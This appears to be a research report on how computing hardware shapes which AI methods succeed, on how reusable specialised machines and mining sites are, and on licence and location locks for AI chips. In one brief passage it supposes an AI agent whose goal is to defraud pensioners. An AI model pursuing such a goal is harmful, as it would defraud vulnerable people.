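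A better argument for matrix multiplication is that it can use each number many times before fetching another. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, reports that efficiency increasingly depends on data movement. Reusing numbers reduces that movement and so saves energy on GPUs, CPUs and future chips alike, which suggests that the success of matrix multiplication on GPUs partly reflects real merit.

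This defence is most persuasive for machines that keep memory separate from arithmetic. Hooker points out that the brain runs about 85 billion neurons on roughly the power of an electric shaver, and it learns through local changes to its connections. Quite different methods might work best on hardware with a similar layout. Moving data farther would still take more time and energy, so methods that reuse nearby data would probably keep some advantage.

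Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg would rather see designers make today's accelerators more general, as Nvidia did when it made graphics chips programmable enough for scientific work, than abandon them. They consider a chip too specialised if it can't run new approaches as they appear. By that standard a GPU is only just general enough for capsule networks, because running them on one takes a lot of tedious programming.

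### Transformers and recurrent networks

The transformer is the obvious modern suspect for a lottery winner. Before it appeared in 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of the text, as Mamba does. The simplest kind updates its summary h at each token x by

h(new) = tanh(W × h(old) + x)

where W is a grid of weights and tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The squashing makes it impossible to combine two steps into one beforehand, so training on 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 steps in a row. A transformer can process all 1,024 positions at once during training, and a GPU is much better at that.

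Counting arithmetic operations instead of hours shows roughly how both types would compare on a machine whose speed didn't depend on the order of the work. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, comparing transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with extra controls over what information they keep and discard. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as many to reach a more demanding level. Extrapolated to the amounts of computing that developers used in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold.

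If those figures are right, running faster on GPUs was not the only reason the transformer won. The LSTM would still have been far behind on a chip that performed its operations as efficiently as a GPU performs a transformer's. To close the gap at the more demanding level, the chip would have had to perform the LSTM's operations 29 times as efficiently as a GPU performs a transformer's.

But the LSTM may have been less well tuned than the transformer, as well as less suited to the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues used small models, with at most 29 million weights, and a plain LSTM design that would have been available in 2012. They found very little earlier research on scaling up LSTMs, and they point out that the field took many years to find the best settings for transformers. Researchers did that work partly because transformers were cheap to train. The hardware lottery could therefore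 explain some of the transformer's measured advantage, even though the comparison ignores speed.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) removed the obstacle to parallel training. Its program guesses the summary at every position in the text, checks how far each guess is from what the update rule requires, and then replaces the rule with a straight-line approximation near the guess. These approximate steps can be combined in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 tokens. The program uses the result as a better guess and repeats the process. Three repetitions were enough in all the paper's tests, so the GPU does about 30 rounds of parallel work instead of 1,024 consecutive steps.

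The Apple team reports that this method ran up to 665 times as fast as computing the steps one by one. The team used it to train recurrent networks with nearly 7 billion weights and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba2, a later version of Mamba. The table gives each network's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would carry the same uncertainty as the model's prediction. It also gives the accuracy of a small, single-layer version on parity, the task of determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The GRU, or gated recurrent unit, is a simpler relative of the LSTM.

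| Network | Perplexity, large version (lower is better) | Accuracy at parity, single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 8.62 | 51% |
| Simplified LSTM | 9.16 | 100% |
| Simplified GRU | 9.19 | 100% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 53% |

Both recurrent networks had slightly better perplexity than the transformer. Results were mixed on tests of common sense and knowledge. The transformer did better than the simplified LSTM on one test of pronouns but worse on one of science questions. Every model scored around 25 per cent on a broad exam with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing.

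Danieli and colleagues came closest to testing a proper counterfactual for the transformer. They found that older recurrent networks became competitive once programmers had removed their disadvantage on parallel hardware. This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, but the two teams tested rather different networks. Danieli and colleagues took a modern transformer, replaced its attention layers (which compare tokens with one another) with recurrent ones, and added two features from Mamba. Perhaps much of the transformer's advantage over older networks came from the layers around attention.

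Danieli and colleagues also had to simplify the recurrent networks to suit a GPU, and one of these simplified networks finally matched the transformer. In a normal LSTM, every number in the summary can affect every other number at the next step. Combining two steps of a summary with d numbers therefore takes about d³ operations, which is far too many when d is in the thousands. In the simplified version, each number depends only on its own previous value and the new input, so the number of operations is proportional to d. Later layers then mix the numbers.

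In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison that also counts operations. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, which are modern descendants of the LSTM, each with between 80 million and 7 billion weights. For any given number of operations, the xLSTM predicted text more accurately. Attention takes more operations as texts get longer, and the operations saved by avoiding it could go towards a larger xLSTM. Beck and colleagues developed the xLSTM themselves, so an independent replication would be useful. The version they tested also uses a recurrent layer that a GPU can train in parallel.

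So recurrent networks have come back mostly by becoming more like the programs that GPUs already run well. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which shows how far designers will go to suit the hardware, argues that older recurrent networks were poor at language mainly because their summaries were too small. In the usual design, enlarging the summary makes the grid W too large. If h holds 4,096 numbers, W needs 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million, weights, which no longer fit in the fast memory beside a GPU's arithmetic units. Arranging the same 4,096 numbers as a 64-by-64 grid allows a 64-by-64 grid of weights to update them. Each update is then a matrix multiplication, the operation that the GPU's specialised circuits do best.

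Mishra and colleagues kept the squashing function, so their network still has to take its steps in order and is slow to train. They found that a single such layer in a network made mostly of faster ones gave much of the benefit. Here the hardware affected even how many layers of each type went into the model. It is hard to say whether the small summaries of older networks were a fault in the idea or a consequence of the chips, because on different chips a big summary might have taken much less time to compute.

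*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) is less optimistic about the revival. It notes that parallel training computes exactly what the original recurrent network would have computed, including anything the network does badly, and that recurrent designs still struggle to compete with transformers. Mishra and colleagues agree that recurrent networks have a serious weakness, because they have to fit a whole text into a summary and can lose a detail they need later. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, which is an advantage on any hardware for someone who wants to find one clause in a long contract.

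A direct test would train the same rival methods on two very different kinds of chip and see whether the ranking changed. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) shows why people rarely do this. It compares 20 modifications of the transformer on one company's accelerator. As a check, its researchers retrained the unmodified model on Nvidia's A100 and got the same result to within 0.0001. They didn't retrain the modified versions, because that would have taken about as many resources as the original experiment. Both chips also specialise in matrix multiplication, so a method that needed something else would have done badly on both.

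On this evidence, hardware had a large influence on when neural networks succeeded and which of them people worked to improve. There is much less evidence that it made a clearly worse method win. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that transformers' fit with GPUs attracted better tools and more investment, but that this doesn't prove the alternatives were superior. Hooker's conclusion that success is weak evidence of merit still mostly holds, since it only requires that nobody has given the losing methods a comparable chance.

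### Could AI write the missing code?

An unusual method is often slow only because nobody has written good code for it. Danieli and colleagues' work on the LSTM is an example. Their first fast version, partly written in PyTorch, ran at half the speed of Mamba. They then rewrote the whole calculation as a single low-level GPU program, which ran three times as fast on the same type of chip, or 1.5 times the speed of Mamba. A researcher who had stopped after the first version would have wrongly concluded that the method was slow.

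Few researchers can write such programs, so a tool that did it for them would make unusual ideas much easier to test. In 2018 Facebook released Tensor Comprehensions, which searches automatically for fast GPU code. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used it on parts of a capsule network and made training 2.2 times as fast. Barham and Isard had mixed results with tools of this type. In one test, an hour's search for an ordinary convolution produced code that was eight times slower than it should have been. In another, Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find code that ran faster than an expert's hand-tuned program. That search covered only one operation, whereas a complete network has many, and the ways they arrange their data in memory must be compatible.

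Language models that write code could in principle do better, because they can change the algorithm as well as search for the best way to run a fixed one. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest on Computer Architecture Today that AI could search for algorithms and chip designs together, but they give no test results. We can't infer from the 2018 work how well a language model would do. A useful experiment would be to have one write fast code for an operation that few people have optimised. Good results on a standard convolution would be weak evidence, because the model could imitate the many published examples.

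Even excellent code-writing tools would remove only part of the bias. They would speed up popular methods too, and no program can add a missing circuit to a finished chip. Researchers would also still need money for large experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as computing increased. A new method whose advantage also grows with computing could look unimpressive in every experiment its inventor can afford.

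### From methods to goals

A chip that makes some methods expensive is only biased against a goal if the goal needs one of those methods. Most goals can be reached in several ways, and an agent can switch to whichever is cheapest on the hardware it has. The disadvantage to a goal g could be written as

penalty(g) = cost of the cheapest adequate method on available chips / cost of the cheapest adequate method on the best chips for g

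with both costs covering everything the agent pays for. If a goal has a penalty of 1, the agent loses nothing by using ordinary hardware. Hardware favours one goal over another only if their penalties differ.

Two agents might both need fluent text, one to get its poems read by as many people as possible and one to defraud pensioners. If chips changed so much that nobody could run recurrent networks, both agents would use transformers instead. On the figures from Danieli and colleagues, their models' perplexity would be 9.55 instead of 9.16, about 4 per cent worse. This penalty is small and, more importantly, the same for both agents. The hardware would strongly favour transformers over recurrent networks without favouring either agent's goal.

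When one method fails at a task, an agent may still be able to reach its goal by another. In the table above, the single-layer transformer does very badly at parity, but an agent that only wanted to know whether a long string had an odd number of 1s wouldn't need a recurrent network, because it could count them with a few lines of ordinary code. The same is true of harder tasks of this kind, such as following five cups while somebody keeps swapping them. According to Mishra and colleagues, a transformer can't do this for arbitrarily long sequences unless it writes out its intermediate results, provided that a widely held assumption in the theory of computation is true. But a transformer could recognise each swap in a video and pass it to a small conventional program that keeps track of the cups.

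Suppose an agent's only final goal is to follow a certain chain of numbers as far as it can, where each number is computed from the one before by a rule with no known shortcut. If it runs the chain on the P100, the GPU that Thompson and Spanuth compared with an Intel CPU, it can use only one arithmetic unit, at about a third of the CPU's clock speed. Assuming that both chips take the same number of clock cycles per step, the agent progresses about a third as fast as it would on the CPU. An agent whose work splits into thousands of similar pieces gets 40 to 50 times as many calculations per second from the GPU as from the CPU.

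Replacing the CPU with the GPU therefore changes the relative prospects of these two goals by a factor of at least 120. In practice CPUs are still on sale, so the chain-following agent can buy one. But when most of the investment goes into parallel chips, CPU designers have less money to spend on making single chains faster. This puts the agent in much the same position as the databases in Thompson and Spanuth's slow lane. The agent might still want some GPUs if it could rent them out and spend the income on better CPUs.

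## What can be reused when the purpose of a machine ends?

The buyer of a single-purpose machine is betting that its job will last. If the job ends early, the owner can sell the machine, look for another use for it or scrap it. Economists worked out much of the theory of such bets by the 1990s, with steel plants and aircraft factories in mind. The evidence on computers is more recent, and much of it comes from cryptocurrency miners that later found a better use for their electricity.

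### Irreversible investment

An investment is irreversible if the investor can't get the money back by selling what they bought. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that this usually happens because equipment suits only one industry or one firm. A steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, the plant is worth little to other steel companies too. Office computers can be used in any industry, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price, partly because buyers worry about getting a bad one.

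An investor who can wait may do better to delay a project even if it passes the test business schools usually teach, which is that its expected income, discounted to today's money, at least covers its cost. Pindyck shows this with an imaginary factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the expected income is worth $1,100, so building at once gives an expected profit of $300. But an investor who waits a year, and then builds only if the price has gone up, has an expected profit of $386 in today's money. Waiting gives up a year's income but avoids the risk of owning a factory whose widgets sell for $50.

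Resale value can change whether the investor should build now or wait. Suppose the investor builds now and can sell the factory next year if the price falls. On the same figures, building now is better than waiting only if that sale would bring in more than $740, about 92 per cent of what the factory cost. Even a fairly small loss on resale can therefore be a reason to delay.

Pindyck and Avinash Dixit later developed this theory in their 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*. An earlier paper, McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), found that under reasonable assumptions an investor should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Waiting is also risky, because a competitor may take the market first.

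Asset specificity also affects the relationship between buyer and supplier, as the economist Oliver Williamson (2009) explained in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*. Before anyone invests, a buyer may have many suppliers to choose from. Once a supplier has built equipment that only this buyer needs, the two depend on each other, and either can try to change the terms. Williamson expects them to sign a long-term contract or merge. He adds that designers can make a product less specific if they accept worse performance.

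An asset can have many possible uses and still be highly specific. Klein (2007), in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*, discusses a separate term for the range of uses, Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward's "plasticity". For example, a low-speed wind tunnel left the aerospace industry in the 1990s, and its new owner rented it out for $900 an hour to designers of bicycle helmets and to architects studying the air flow between buildings. Few of these customers needed its top wind speed of 270 miles per hour, so a feature that had been expensive to build was now worth almost nothing.

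### What closing aerospace plants got for their equipment

The wind tunnel example comes from *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001), which followed the equipment of three large aerospace plants in southern California. Two had closed and the third was winding down after military orders fell at the end of the Cold War. The sales records covered more than 20,000 lots, from milling machines to cafeteria chairs, which sold for a total of $18.7 million. Ramey and Shapiro used business directories and telephone calls to identify the buyers' industries.

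One plant also supplied the original price and date of purchase for 129 of its most valuable lots. Ramey and Shapiro adjusted these prices for inflation and deducted the estimated loss of value from age alone, which averaged about 5 per cent a year. Even after this deduction, the equipment sold for only 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. The table gives their estimates of what a new machine would fetch if its owner had to resell it at once.

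| Equipment | Lots in the sample | Resale price of a machine that cost $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Forklifts and similar | 6 | $59,000 |
| Machine tools | 99 | $38,000 |
| Measuring instruments | 7 | $38,000 |
| Ovens, computers and other items | 8 | $32,000 |
| Profilers, which move and cut large pieces of wing or fuselage | 7 | $17,000 |

Some of these samples are tiny. The forklift figure could plausibly be anywhere from about $36,000 to $82,000, but it is still well above the figure for profilers. Profilers can be 75 feet long, and few other industries cut pieces of metal that large. Ramey and Shapiro left out two even bulkier items. The plant had to take them apart to sell them, and they lost about 96 per cent of their value.

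The plants closed for lack of orders and sold all their equipment, so the low prices probably don't reflect a selection of their worst machines. The prices partly reflect bad timing. Ramey and Shapiro compare the result with airliners, which airlines sold to each other in the 1980s while the industry was growing. Adjusted for age, the loss on resale was only about 3 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

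Aerospace companies bought 24 per cent of the equipment by value, although they accounted for less than 1 per cent of American private spending on new equipment. Metalworking and machinery firms bought 28 per cent, and dealers, who may have sold some of it back to aerospace companies, bought 23 per cent. Most of the equipment was therefore reused in other industries, but it was worth more to aerospace companies, which paid about 40 per cent more than outsiders for similar equipment of the same age.

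That premium is probably the best estimate of how much value the equipment lost by changing industry. If an outsider pays $100 for something that an aerospace company would buy for $140, its specificity is 1 − 100/140, or 0.29. The much bigger losses in the table also include the effect of weak demand and the cost of finding a buyer. Ramey and Shapiro think the premium understates specificity, because the aerospace buyers were also short of orders.

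Owners who could afford to wait found better buyers. A company with plenty of cash spent four months selling one plant's equipment privately before it held an auction, and 32 per cent of the equipment sales went to aerospace companies. The share was 4.6 per cent at another plant, whose heavily indebted owner used only auctions. In an earlier slump, one of the plants ran at very low levels for almost a decade without selling its equipment, which may have been sensible given how little the equipment would have fetched.

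Flexible equipment reduces these losses but costs more at the start. Managers at a car factory told Ramey and Shapiro that the firm had paid an extra 10 or 15 per cent for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure.

### How large a gain justifies a specialised machine?

The rule below is the report's own and uses only ordinary discounting. Suppose two machines cost the same. The specialised one earns S a year until its task ends, and nothing after that. The general one earns G a year and moves to other work when the task ends. The task has a constant chance of ending, at a rate of h per year, so it lasts 1/h years on average. Both machines wear out at rate d, and the owner discounts future income at rate p.

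Each rate reduces the income the owner can expect from later years, so the value of a machine is its yearly income divided by the sum of the rates that apply to it:

value of the specialised machine = S / (p + d + h)

value of the general machine = G / (p + d)

The specialised machine is worth more if

S/G > 1 + h/(p + d)

With a discount rate of 10 per cent (p = 0.1) and machines that last five years on average (d = 0.2), a specialised machine must earn 2.7 times as much per year as a general-purpose one if its task lasts two years on average (h = 0.5). If the task lasts six months on average (h = 2), it must earn 7.7 times as much. The table shows how the required gain changes with the discount rate.

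| Average length of the task | Impatient owner (p = 0.3) | p = 0.1 | Patient owner (p = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| Two years | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Ten years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Permanent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A patient owner demands a larger gain before choosing a specialised machine, because patient owners care more about later years. The specialised machine earns its extra income early, while the general machine's advantage comes after the task has ended. The required gain is also larger for machines that last longer, because they are more likely to outlive their task.

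If the task is permanent, h is zero and the threshold is exactly 1. Patience then makes no difference, and any gain justifies the specialised machine, because flexibility has no value to an owner who is certain never to need it.

The rule gives a rough estimate for Taalas. If its claimed 2.7-fold saving per token over Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs is a fair measure of S/G, hardwiring roughly breaks even for a model that stays in demand for two years on average. The saving is much too small for a model that people abandon after six months.

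Two assumptions in the rule favour the general machine. The first is that the specialised machine has no resale value. If it can be sold for a share s of the general machine's value at that time, the threshold falls to 1 + (1 − s)h/(p + d). With s at 30 per cent, the two-year threshold falls from 2.7 to 2.2.

Second, the general machine moves to new work without any loss. If it loses a share m of its value at every move, the threshold becomes

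(p + d + h) / (p + d + mh)

With the 41 per cent loss that Ramey and Shapiro estimated for forklifts, the two-year threshold is only about 1.6. The loss matters most to an owner who has to sell the machine. A company that loads a new program onto its own GPU loses much less, so the simple rule may be more accurate for computers.

### Bitcoin chips and Bitcoin sites

A Bitcoin-mining ASIC computes SHA-256, a hash function that turns any piece of data into 256 bits that look random. The first miner to find an input that produces a low enough number earns new bitcoins. The chip can also mine a few smaller currencies that use the same function, but it has no use outside mining.

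A miner with expensive electricity can still sell its chips to one with cheaper electricity. Resale gives little protection against a fall in the price of bitcoin, though, because the value of every such chip depends on that price. ABC Money's *Bitcoin Mining Was Supposed to Be Dead, Then AI Compute Changed Everything* (2026), a thinly sourced article, puts the average cost of mining one bitcoin at listed companies at $79,995 in early 2026, when the price was between $67,000 and $70,000. If those figures are right, the companies were losing about $10,000 to $13,000 on each coin.

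Many mining companies are now converting their sites to AI. For example, IREN, which mines in Texas and British Columbia, wrote down the value of its assets by $638.8 million in the year to June 2026, mainly because it was taking mining hardware out of use (IREN, 2026). That is more than the $578.2 million it earned from mining in the same year. Its quarterly write-downs grew from $31.8 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $450.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, as the conversion sped up. By then the company was earning slightly more from renting out AI chips than from mining.

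The $638.8 million write-down, which also includes some other items, measures how much value IREN's hardware has lost in the company's accounts, not what the company paid for it or what it would sell for second-hand. It shows that IREN expects to recover far less from these machines than it had assumed.

The chips could still mine Bitcoin, but IREN removed them because AI customers would pay more for the same electricity. In the flexibility rule, h should therefore include the chance that the machine will lose its place on the site to a use that earns more.

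The sites have kept much more of their value. At Childress in Texas, IREN is reusing 60 megawatts of existing data centres to house air-cooled Blackwell GPUs for a five-year, $3.4 billion contract with Nvidia. It is also building four new liquid-cooled data centres there for Microsoft, but these reuse little more than the land and the power supply.

An existing grid connection is valuable because a new one takes years to get. In February 2026 IREN announced a large new campus in Oklahoma. The grid connection studies were already complete, but IREN expected electricity only from 2028. A mining site that already has a substation can start running AI workloads much sooner.

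Still, reusing a site saves only part of the cost of an AI data centre. A $3.6 billion loan and a $1.9 billion prepayment covered 95 per cent of IREN's spending on GPUs for the Microsoft contract. The GPUs therefore cost about $5.8 billion, and the old mining hardware could not reduce that amount.

Other miners are making the same change. Amir (2026), in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*, reports that the developer AiOnX bought a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets to convert its sites. Bitcoinist's *Keel Infrastructure Shuts US Bitcoin Mining Sites* describes how Keel, formerly Bitfarms, stopped mining at all its American sites while continuing in Canada. It warns that AI needs more reliable power, better networks and different cooling, so an old mine with a good grid connection may still need extensive building work. Core Scientific expected to stop hosting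 other companies' mining machines by the end of 2026, according to Protos' *Can the pivot to AI save crypto miners?*

It is unclear how much investors value these conversions. ABC Money cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a megawatt devoted to AI adds over ten times as much to a company's valuation as one devoted to mining. Yet Protos found that shares in miners that had switched to AI had only slightly outperformed those of other miners in 2026. Perhaps investors already expected most miners to convert, since several companies in the comparison group were also signing AI leases.

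Some industries' buildings are harder to reuse. The first two aerospace plants in Ramey and Shapiro's study sold no buildings. Removing asbestos and meeting other environmental rules often cost more than old plants would sell for, so many owners demolished them.

### The GPUs that Ethereum no longer needed

Mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, is an unusually clear example of a task that ended on a known date. Ethereum's hash function needed a lot of memory, which reduced the advantage of specialised chips, so many people mined it with ordinary graphics cards. Mining stopped on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system in which people who deposit its currency take turns approving transactions.

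The graphics cards could do other things straight away. Some owners moved to mining smaller currencies, but so many did this at once that the income soon failed to cover most people's electricity. Many others sold their cards to people who wanted them for games. Used cards had already been getting cheaper for months, as cryptocurrency prices fell and Nvidia prepared a new generation, so it is hard to tell how much the switch itself lowered prices.

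Few of the cards were much use for large AI models. A typical one, Nvidia's RTX 3080, came with 10 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold even Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per weight. The processors were general-purpose, but mining rigs tended to connect each card to the rest of the machine by a single narrow link, which was enough for mining but far too slow for cards working together on one model.

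CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum mining company, had an advantage because it was already renting out GPUs for other work before mining ended. It later bought large numbers of data-centre GPUs and became one of the biggest specialists in renting them to AI companies. By then, its experience and customers were probably worth more than its old mining cards.

### How fast do AI GPUs lose value?

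An AI company can switch a GPU to a new model in minutes, but the GPU still loses value as better GPUs come out. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year, which gives a rough idea of how fast. If owners can only charge as much per calculation on an old GPU as on a new one, the old GPU's yearly income falls by a third each year. That would leave 30 per cent of its original income after three years and about 9 per cent after six.

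The price of renting an H100 fell from as much as $8 an hour in 2023 to between $2 and $3 at several suppliers by 2025. Amazon cut its standard price for machines with H100s by about 44 per cent in June 2025. Then the market tightened, and in January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserved time on machines with the newer H200 by about 15 per cent. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that when the contract for one batch of H100s ended, the company had rented them out again at 95 per cent of the original price.

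One batch is not much evidence, especially from a company whose finances depend on old GPUs staying valuable. But prices might hold up better than the calculation suggests, because a customer who needs a GPU this month can't rent one that Nvidia hasn't delivered yet. In August 2026 IREN reported that its contract prices were rising, from over $20 million per megawatt in recent three-year contracts to about $25 million in current negotiations. Those prices are for newer chips, but a shortage of new chips should also help the owners of old ones.

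Resale prices are harder to establish than rents because dealers usually advertise their asking prices but keep actual sale prices private. A used data-centre GPU may come in a server that needs special power and cooling, which limits who can use it.

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that they were spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, given Nvidia's product cycle of two to three years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciated the chips over four to six years, based on how long they lasted in practice, and that A100s from 2020 were still in heavy use. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and Nvidia wants customers to believe that its chips last.

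A chip's assumed life makes a big difference to its owner's reported profits. An H100 that cost $26,000 adds about $8,700 a year to a company's expenses if the company spreads the cost evenly over three years, and about $4,300 if it uses six. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

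Burry and Nvidia were partly answering different questions. A chip can stay busy while earning much less than it did when new. People still use six-year-old A100s, which shows that their rent covers electricity and other running costs, but not that the chips have kept much of their value.

Contracts can move the risk from the owner to the customer. IREN says its recent three-year contracts pay back its investment in about two years and that customers have been paying 45 to 55 per cent of the cost of the GPUs in advance. Lenders seem to care more about the customer than the hardware. IREN pays 6 per cent interest on the loan for its Microsoft contract, but 9 per cent on a loan for GPUs that will serve customers with lower credit ratings.

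Rapid obsolescence makes flexibility less valuable, because a general machine earns less by the time it moves to new work. If better chips reduce the income from both specialised and general machines by a third each year, d in the flexibility rule is about 0.4 even if neither machine ever breaks. With p at 0.1, the gain required of a specialised machine falls from 2.7 to 2.0 for a two-year task, and from 7.7 to 5.0 for a six-month task. If Nvidia is right that GPUs keep their value for longer, buyers should demand a larger gain before they give up flexibility.

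### From the power line to the hardwired model

Like Pindyck's steel plant, a fab (a factory that makes chips) has almost no use outside its industry, so its owner would lose heavily if demand for all kinds of chips collapsed. But it can switch from one customer's design to another's by changing the masks, provided that both designs use the same manufacturing process. A fab that makes AI chips could make processors for hospitals or missiles with mostly the same equipment.

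Chips tend to lose flexibility as they are manufactured. A blank wafer can become any chip the factory makes, a partly made Taalas chip can take any model that fits its base design, and a finished one runs a single model.

The table shows what a new user could keep at each layer. The last row is based on the design of Taalas's chip, because these chips are too new for anyone to have retired many of them.

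| Layer | What a new use can keep | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply and grid connection | Nearly everything, if the new use is on the same site | IREN and Keel, in Bitcoinist's account, are moving power from mining to AI |
| Land and buildings | The land, and the buildings if they suit the new equipment | IREN reuses old halls for air-cooled GPUs but builds new ones for liquid cooling; many owners of old aerospace plants demolished them |
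| Cooling, wiring and networks | Some, often after expensive upgrades | ABC Money describes electricians fitting thicker cables at a former mine in Texas |
| Fabs | Most of the equipment, for other chips made by the same process | The same factories can make AI chips and CPUs |
| CPUs and GPUs | The whole chip, though its income falls as better ones appear | Ethereum miners sold cards to gamers; cloud companies still rent out A100s from 2020 |
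| Tensor processors | The whole chip, for other neural networks | Google rents TPUs to customers who run their own models |
| Bitcoin ASICs | The chip for more mining, or its materials as scrap | IREN wrote down $638.8 million in a year, mainly on mining hardware |
| Hardwired-model chips | The chip for as long as someone wants its model, then only scrap | Taalas has to make a new chip to change the model |

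## Can general-purpose chips be locked to one owner or use?

Engineers can lock a GPU so that a chip capable of almost any job works only for certain people, in certain places or on certain programs. The lock on an iPhone is similar, since its software won't run anything for someone without the passcode. Such a lock can make a chip nearly worthless to whoever takes it, even though the chip can still do all the same calculations. A Bitcoin-mining chip, by contrast, can't run a language model because it lacks the necessary circuits.

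### Signatures, keys and licences

Most of these locks begin with firmware, the basic software a chip loads when it starts. The manufacturer computes a hash of the firmware and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The chip contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. If anyone has altered the firmware, the check fails and the chip doesn't load it. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

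A manufacturer can also give a chip its own secret key, which never leaves the chip. This allows remote attestation, in which someone elsewhere sends the chip a random number and the chip returns that number with a hash of its current firmware, both signed with the key. The signature shows which chip replied and what firmware it was running, and the random number shows that the reply is new. Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has tampered with chips in its data centres.

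Attestation only produces information, but an operating licence also gives an authority control over the chip. The licence is a signed message that lets one particular chip run until a certain date or for a certain amount of work, after which the chip stops unless a new licence arrives. The authority can therefore stop a chip by not renewing its licence, without having to get an order to it. If licences last three months and the authority decides at a random moment not to renew one, the chip runs for another six weeks on average. With daily licences the chip would stop much sooner, but a day-long breakdown at the licensing office would also stop the chips of every law-abiding customer.

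### Nvidia's mining limits

Nvidia tried to limit one use of its graphics cards in 2021, when Ethereum miners were buying so many that gamers couldn't get them. In February it announced that software for its new RTX 3060 card would detect signs of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the card's mining speed by about half, without affecting games. In May it extended the limit to new versions of several higher-priced cards.

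Nvidia introduced a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP (cryptocurrency mining processors), which had no sockets for a monitor. These brought in about $550 million in the financial year to January 2022, but quarterly sales fell from $266 million in the summer to $24 million in the final quarter. The limits on gaming cards slowed miners for a while but had lost much of their effect before Ethereum mining ended in September 2022.

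Nvidia wanted to keep away people who bought cards for mining, but its software could only detect a type of calculation. The limit therefore affected a gamer who mined overnight to pay for the card, and at first did little to someone who bought twenty cards to mine a different currency. Nvidia restricted its CMP cards more crudely, by giving them nowhere to plug in a screen. When mining ended, their owners couldn't simply sell them to gamers, as owners of ordinary cards did.

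### Users, places and workloads

Most proposals to lock AI chips grew out of American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China but can't control where a chip goes after it is sold. CNAS proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip unless it had valid firmware and, where required, a current licence. A regulator could then target specific users by refusing to renew the licence of anyone who had acquired a chip illegally.

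Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), proposed a similar licence called "offline licensing". They also proposed a "fixed set", in which chips can exchange data quickly only within a small group. The owner can run any program on the group but can't join it to thousands of other chips to train a very large model. The paper presents these features as a way for chips to qualify for exemption from export controls.

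*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, that can inspect everything going in or out. The enclosure wipes the secret keys if someone tampers with it. Software on the guarantee processor can only report on the chip's work or also enforce rules about it, and the rules can change later. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner could change them alone, or a group of governments would all have to agree to a change.

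One such rule might limit how much computation goes into training a model. Each guarantee processor would attach a signed receipt to its results, recording the number of operations used to produce them. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 5 × 10²⁰ operations, the receipts add up to 10²¹. The system could then certify that training took fewer than, say, 2 × 10²¹ operations without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model.

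To restrict where chips are used, a trusted computer at a known location can send a chip a signal and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports location checks, says they are accurate to about 50 miles (80 kilometres) and can be added with only a software update.

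The table compares these restrictions by what they target.

| Target | Mechanism | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| User | Licence for one chip, which expires unless the issuer renews it | Hardware licences for some commercial products; for AI chips, proposals |
| Place | Timed signals between the chip and a known location | Nvidia software that can report location; automatic shutdown outside an area is a proposal |
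| Kind of calculation | Software that recognises a program, or signed records of the work | Nvidia's 2021 mining limits; limits on AI training are proposals |
| Size of the system | Fast connections only within a fixed group of chips | Proposals |

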